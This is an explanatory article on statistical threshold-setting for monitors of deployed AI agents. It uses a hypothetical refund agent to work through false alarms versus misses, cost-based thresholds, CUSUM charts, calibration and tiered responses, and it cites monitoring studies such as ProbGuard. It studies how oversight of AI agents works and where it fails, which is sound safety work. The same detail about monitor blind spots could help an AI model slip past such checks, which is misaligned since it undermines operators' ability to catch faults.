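Suppose a monitor gives each of the refund agent's runs a risk score just before the payment. On a typical day, in 10 of the 10,000 runs, the agent is about to pay a $90 refund that the customer isn't owed. The other 9,990 count as sound here, though some fail in ordinary ways that this monitor isn't meant to catch. At its current threshold, the monitor catches 90% of the bad refunds and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs.

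| | Bad refund | Sound run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 |

The monitor misses 10% of bad refunds and wrongly flags 2% of sound runs. Only 9 of its 209 alarms, or 4%, are true, because sound runs outnumber bad refunds 999 to 1. A flagged run is still 43 times more likely to be a bad refund than a run picked at random. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to catch the same nine bad refunds while wrongly flagging only 9 of the 9,990 sound runs, or about 0.09%.

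Raising the threshold can't achieve this, because it also lets more bad refunds through. The next table assumes that the risk scores of sound and bad runs follow two bell curves with averages 3.3 standard deviations apart, which fits the figures above.

| Threshold | Bad refunds caught | Bad refunds missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,560 | 0.6% |
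| Middle | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |
| High | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Half of this monitor's alarms are true only at a threshold where it misses about half the bad refunds. To improve on this, the operator needs a more informative signal or a second check. Suppose a judge with access to the order records examines the 209 flagged runs, confirms 90% of the bad refunds among them and clears 95% of the sound runs. About 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 45% are true. The share of bad refunds caught falls from 90% to 81%. This works only if the judge and the monitor make different mistakes. If both rely on the conversation alone, a plausible message may cause both to miss the same bad refund.

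Running the expensive analysis only as a second check also saves money, because few cases reach it. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its real-time classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the traffic that check flags.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let p be the probability that a run is bad, given the evidence so far. If the operator acts, it pays for a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, it pays for a miss with probability p. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), which gives:

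act when p > (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The loss from a miss here is the harm the operator would have avoided by acting on a real failure, minus the loss the action itself would have caused.

Holding a refund while an employee checks it is cheap, and the shop can reverse the hold within minutes. If the check costs $3 in staff time, a false alarm costs $3, and missing a bad $90 refund costs $87, which is the $90 lost minus the $3 saved by not checking. The shop should therefore hold a $90 refund if the chance that it is bad is more than 3 ÷ (3 + 87), or 3.3%.

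The threshold should be at the point where a run just above it has a 3.3% chance of being bad. Under the bell-curve assumption, a run just above the middle threshold has only a 0.4% chance, so checking it wastes money. The average for all runs flagged at that threshold is 4%, but only because it includes some very suspicious runs. At the best threshold, the monitor catches 7.3 bad refunds a day and raises 32 false alarms. Its mistakes cost about $330 a day, compared with $690 at the middle threshold and $430 at the high one. Four in five alarms are still false at this best setting, so a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a threshold is too low.

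Some actions are expensive and irreversible. Suppose a fault may have caused the shop to underpay many refunds, and the shop is considering emailing a warning to the day's 10,000 customers. A needless warning would cost $20,000 in phone calls and lost trust, and the shop couldn't unsend it. If the underpayments are real, staying silent would cost $30,000 more than sending the warning. The shop should send it only if the probability of a real fault is above 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 30,000), or 40%.

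This calculation assumes the shop must decide immediately. If two hours of reading traces would settle the question, waiting is probably better even at 50%, because the shop can still send the email later but can't retract it once it's sent.

An operator that can't measure the harm from a miss or a false alarm can still estimate how much worse a miss is. If a miss is between 10 and 50 times as bad, the threshold for checking a run lies between 9% (at 10 times) and 2% (at 50 times). A run with a 15% chance of being bad needs a check at either threshold and one with a 0.5% chance needs none, so a better estimate of the ratio only matters for runs between 2% and 9%. The operator also has to confirm that the risk scores are accurate probabilities. For example, about 3% of the runs that score 3% should turn out to be bad.

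### When reviewers' time is the limit

At five minutes per check, 209 alarms take more than 17 hours a day. If the shop has one employee with five hours to spare, that person can check only 60 runs. Checking 60 of the 209 at random would catch 2.6 bad refunds on average. The higher threshold from the cost rule would raise about 39 alarms, and the same employee could check them all and catch 7.3. Lowering a threshold can therefore let more failures past the staff.

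When staff don't have time to check every flagged run, the operator can rank the runs by expected loss, which is the probability of failure times the cost of a miss, and have staff start at the top. A run with a 10% chance of losing $90 comes before one with a 30% chance of losing $20. If the last run that staff reach still has an expected loss well above the $3 cost of a check, adding reviewers would save more money than it costs.

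Srikumar and Nguyen cite cybersecurity as a warning, because analysts there receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. In security operations centres, 71% of staff experience burnout. They add that people who review agents also need expertise in the work the agents do. To judge an alert about a bank's agent, for example, a reviewer has to be able to tell whether the agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

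### Repeated looks and many metrics

Daily metrics, such as the share of cases handed to a person, produce false alarms in another way. If a metric follows a bell curve, it goes beyond three standard deviations by chance on 0.27% of days, or about once in 370 looks. With twenty independent metrics, the chance that at least one does so on a given day is:

1 − 0.9973²⁰ = 5.3%

That means a false alarm about once in 19 days. With limits at two standard deviations, 61% of days would bring at least one.

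The usual adjustment for repeated checks, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed number of false alarms among all the checks. With twenty metrics checked daily, an average of one false alarm a year allows only one per 7,300 checks, which requires limits at about 3.8 standard deviations. Wider limits also delay the detection of real changes.

| Lasting shift in one metric | Average delay, limits at 3 | Average delay, limits at 3.8 |
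| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 days | About 400 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 days | Nearly 5 days |

The correction is also stricter than necessary when metrics move together, as tool calls, tokens and cost usually do. Operators can instead raise an alarm only when a metric is beyond two standard deviations on the same side for two days in a row. One metric then gives a false alarm about once in 990 days, and twenty give one about every seven weeks. This rule gives far fewer false alarms than the three-standard-deviation limit and is almost as fast, detecting a shift of one standard deviation in 46 days and a shift of three in 2.6 days. Operators can also reserve alarms for the few metrics that would prompt immediate action, and put the rest in a weekly report.

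Checking a single growing sample repeatedly causes the same problem. Suppose the operator tests a new version against the old one at the 5% level and checks the result ten times as the runs come in, stopping at the first significant difference. Even if the versions are equally good, the chance of finding a significant difference is about 19%. The operator should fix the number of runs in advance or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks.

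### Adding up small deviations

A control limit judges each day separately, so it wastes the evidence from a metric that is slightly high every day. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the deviations together:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + deviation − k)

The deviation is the day's value minus the baseline mean, divided by the standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting k makes the sum drift downwards when nothing has changed, and the reset to zero stops earlier low values from masking a later rise. A second sum, with the sign of the deviation reversed, detects falls. In *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift worth detecting, and cites a proof that this choice detects a shift of that size faster than any other chart with the same false alarm rate.

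The refund agent's daily handover rate has a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a short run might look like this:

| Day | Handover rate | Deviation | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.1% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.8% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7.9% | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 8.0% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

No day reached the ordinary upper limit of 8.2%, but the sum passed 5 on day 6. The sum was last at zero on day 2, so the change probably began on day 3. The operator can look for a release or a new shop policy on that date.

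The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average delay of this chart with that of a limit at three standard deviations.

| Lasting shift | Simple limit | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (time to a false alarm) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 days | 38 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
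| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

For the refund agent, a shift of one standard deviation means 40 extra handovers a day. The CUSUM would detect it after about 400 unnecessary handovers, and the simple limit after nearly 1,800. The simple limit is slightly faster for large shifts, so many operators of industrial processes use both. After a repair, the operator can start the sum at h ÷ 2 instead of zero in case the repair failed. This cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 days to 430.

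Bourazas also gives a version for counts, which suits the nightly probe of 500 cases. To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₀ to p₁ in m cases, the operator adds each night's failures to the sum and subtracts:

k = m × ln((1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)) ÷ ln(p₁(1 − p₀) ÷ (p₀(1 − p₁)))

To detect a rise in the failure rate from 12% to 16%, the CUSUM subtracts k = 69.6 from each night's failure count. A sound agent fails about 60 cases a night, so its sum stays near zero, while an agent that fails 80 adds about 10 a night. With the limit at 15, the chart gives a false alarm roughly once in 1,000 nights and detects this rise in about two nights. A simple nightly limit with the same false alarm rate would take 2.6 nights. The advantage is larger for a smaller rise, from 12% to 14%, which the CUSUM detects in roughly 9 nights and the simple limit in 19.

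Because a CUSUM accumulates small differences, it also accumulates any error in the baseline. The refund agent's baseline came from a single pass, so a sound agent's true average could easily be 66 failures a night instead of 60. The chart would then give a false alarm every month or two.

### Runs that depend on one another

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring a deployed model as a problem of this kind. The operator scores each interaction, for example for reliability or safety, and calculates a detection statistic, such as CUSUM, from all the scores so far. The alarm goes off when the statistic first exceeds a limit, which the operator chooses to control false alarms during normal operation. The paper is a discussion without experiments, but it identifies several textbook assumptions that deployed systems violate.

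The delays above assume that each day's value is independent of the last. But an agent's runs can depend on one another, because it keeps notes between conversations or because a slow payment service affects several days in a row. Bourazas shows that a chart designed to give a false alarm once in 200 observations gives one every 38 on average if each deviation carries over half of the previous one. If each deviation tends to reverse half of the previous one, the average rises to 743, which means fewer false alarms than intended and slower detection.

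Some methods need only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the observations would not change their joint probability. Xie argues that this assumption also fails in deployment, because users adapt to earlier answers, information sources change and providers update their models. An agent that is working properly may therefore have no fixed pattern of behaviour. The effect of a fault may also keep changing after it begins, whereas the simplest charts assume one sudden shift to a new level.

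The refund agent's operator can first remove predictable variation. If handovers rise every weekend, the operator can compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays and apply the CUSUM to the differences. The operator can then run the chart on several months of past data from periods when, as staff have confirmed, the agent worked properly, and raise h until false alarms are as rare as intended.

### Calibrating a threshold on known good runs

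If risk scores don't follow a bell curve, the operator can set the threshold directly from examples. Staff collect runs they have checked and found to be good, leaving out any used to design the monitor, and the monitor scores them. To allow a 2% false alarm rate with 1,000 good runs, the operator puts the threshold just below the 20th highest score.

Aiming for a very low false alarm rate takes far more examples. With 1,000 good runs, the lowest rate the operator can aim for is about 0.1%, by setting the threshold at the highest score. The true rate could easily be 0.3%, which would mean 30 false alarms a day instead of 10. If staff mistook five bad runs for good ones and those had the highest scores, the threshold would be too high to catch most failures like them.

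Limits based on a standard deviation have a similar weakness. The handover chart's standard deviation came from only 28 days, so there is about a one in four chance that the estimate is more than 10% too low. If it is exactly 10% too low, limits meant to be at three standard deviations are really at 2.7, and false alarms come every 144 days on average instead of every 370. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends widening the limits to allow for this. In its example, with 100 baseline observations and a chart of weighted averages, the limits widen from 2.94 standard deviations to 3.38. This gives 90% confidence that false alarms will be at least as rare as planned, and slows detection only slightly.

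A threshold must also be set using the same sample sizes as the live comparison. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a monitor for banks that converts an agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The monitor averages these lists separately over the approved reference runs and the latest 100 live runs, then measures the angle between the two averages. A larger angle means more drift.

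Even without drift, the two averages differ by a chance amount roughly proportional to 1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. Splitting the reference runs in half and comparing the halves, a common way to measure this variation, gives the wrong sample sizes.

| Reference runs | Chance variation between halves | Chance variation in live use | Threshold from halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
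| 500 | 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 | 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 | Too low |
| 50 | 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08 | 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.03 | Too high |

For the most critical agents, which had 500 reference runs, the low threshold flagged about 90% of sound agents rather than the intended 5%. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead drew random groups of the actual sizes, such as 500 and 100, from the reference runs 1,000 times, and set the drift threshold so that only the allowed share of draws exceeded it. For one of the least critical agents, which had 50 reference runs, this lowered the threshold from 0.126 to about 0.052. The agent had drifted, and the lower threshold meant it was taken out of service rather than only put under review.

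With the corrected thresholds, the monitor passed all ten sound agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. This is weak evidence about real agents, because the researchers generated the numbers at random, without running a language model, and made the drift large. The sample-size error can also occur with real data. The refund agent's operator would make it by comparing two halves of the 500 benchmark runs to set a limit for differences in the mix of tool calls. In live use, the monitor compares all 500 benchmark runs with 10,000 live runs, so the limit would be almost four times too high.

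### Measuring misses with deliberate faults

Good runs are enough to estimate the false alarm rate, but estimating the miss rate requires known failures. Suppose the shop has records of ten past incidents and the monitor catches nine of them. The observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from nearly zero to 44%. The records are also biased because they contain only incidents that someone noticed, which may be the easiest to detect.

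The operator can also get more failures from the deliberately broken copies of the agent used to choose probe tasks. Staff mix traces from these copies with ordinary ones, and the operator counts how many the monitor flags and how soon. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval for the miss rate narrows to between 5% and 18%. Varying a fault's severity between runs also shows how severe it must be before the monitor flags it. The operator can add a few of these traces to the review queue without telling the reviewers, because a failure is still missed if the monitor flags it but a tired reviewer dismisses it.

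The narrower interval applies only to the kinds of fault the operator created, and real failures may be subtler. Miss rates can differ greatly between kinds of failure, so the operator should report a separate rate for each kind and add a new kind whenever the monitor misses an incident.

### What stricter settings cost

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful work an agent loses as its monitor becomes stricter. The monitor describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It uses 30 recorded runs of each task to estimate how often the agent moves from one situation to another. During a new run, it uses those estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor intervenes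 when the probability of failure is above 10%, which by the cost rule is appropriate when a missed incident is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider.

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Completions lost per unsafe run prevented, compared with the row above |
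| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 1.0 |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.3 |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 |

The last step, from 0.7 to 0.9, makes sense only if an unsafe run is at least 3.8 times as bad as an unfinished task. A kitchen fire surely is that bad, but a $7 overpayment probably isn't.

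Changing the response helped more than adjusting the threshold. When the monitor warned the agent below a threshold of 0.9 instead of stopping it, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. Both results were better than those from stopping the agent below 0.5, and only 0.4 task completions were lost for each unsafe run prevented. A false warning does little harm, so the monitor can warn more freely.

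The researchers also tested the monitor on a driving simulator whose software doesn't use a language model. In one collision scenario, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the advance warning from 12.6 seconds to 38.7 seconds. But the false alarm rate on safe drives rose from 0% at 0.3 to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longer warning has little practical value because, at 0.7, a warning doesn't distinguish a drive heading for a collision from a safe one. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the strict threshold and to errors in the estimated probabilities. Another possible cause is that the monitor learned from scenarios chosen because they led to violations, which would make it overestimate the risk on ordinary drives.

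The evidence is limited because 30 runs per task is far fewer than the researchers' own analysis requires for a formal guarantee, and because the household agent's model is old.

### Several responses instead of one alarm

The cost rule gives a different threshold for each action, so a single alarm threshold can't be right for all of them. Suppose the shop suspects a fault that would cost it $60,000 a day if real. Employees could review 50 runs, approve every refund above $50 themselves, or take over all 10,000 cases. The table compares each response with the one above it.

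| Response | Added cost | Added loss prevented if the fault is real | Worthwhile if the probability of a fault exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log the deviation | Almost nothing | None directly | Any |
| Review 50 runs | $150 | $15,000, by finding the fault sooner | 1% |
| Restrict: staff approve refunds above $50 | $3,000 a day | $30,000 a day | 10% |
| Stop: staff take over all cases | A further $27,000 a day | A further $30,000 a day | 90% |

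Under the cost rule, each threshold is the added cost of a response divided by the added loss it would prevent. If the shop used a single threshold, setting it at 90% would mean doing nothing about a fault that was 80% likely, while setting it at 1% would mean stopping the agent over trivial deviations. Compared with doing nothing, stopping the agent would be worthwhile once a fault was more than 50% likely, because it costs $30,000 and saves $60,000. But restricting the agent already prevents half the loss at a tenth of the cost, so the shop needs much stronger evidence of a fault to justify stopping it.

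Narayanan and Nagaraj set a drift threshold and a second cutoff 50% above it. If drift falls between the two, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps working. If drift exceeds the second cutoff, the agent is taken out of service, along with every agent that depends on its output. The same happens if a review stays open beyond a set number of days, so a warning can't go unreviewed indefinitely. Most false alarms lead only to human review, so few sound agents are taken out of service.

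AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* sorts alarms by type instead of by strength. Performance problems go to an automated investigation, unusual behaviour goes to a person, and anything relevant to security is escalated immediately. According to the guidance, treating every anomaly as equally urgent causes staff to ignore real problems. An operator can combine the two methods by using an alarm's type to choose the queue and its strength to choose the response.

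### What official guidance requires

Regulators leave these numbers to operators. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, but it does not set a maximum miss rate, a maximum false alarm rate or a level of deviation that must trigger an alarm. In the United States, the report by Rao and colleagues describes gaps, barriers and open questions in monitoring deployed systems, and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods.

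A single official threshold would be hard to justify, because the right one depends on how often failures occur and how serious a missed incident or a false alarm is, and both differ between a refund agent and a medical one. A regulator could more usefully ask operators to explain their thresholds. The refund agent's operator can prepare by recording, with each threshold, how serious it assumed each kind of error to be, the good runs and deliberate faults it used for testing, and how many alarms its staff can handle in a day.
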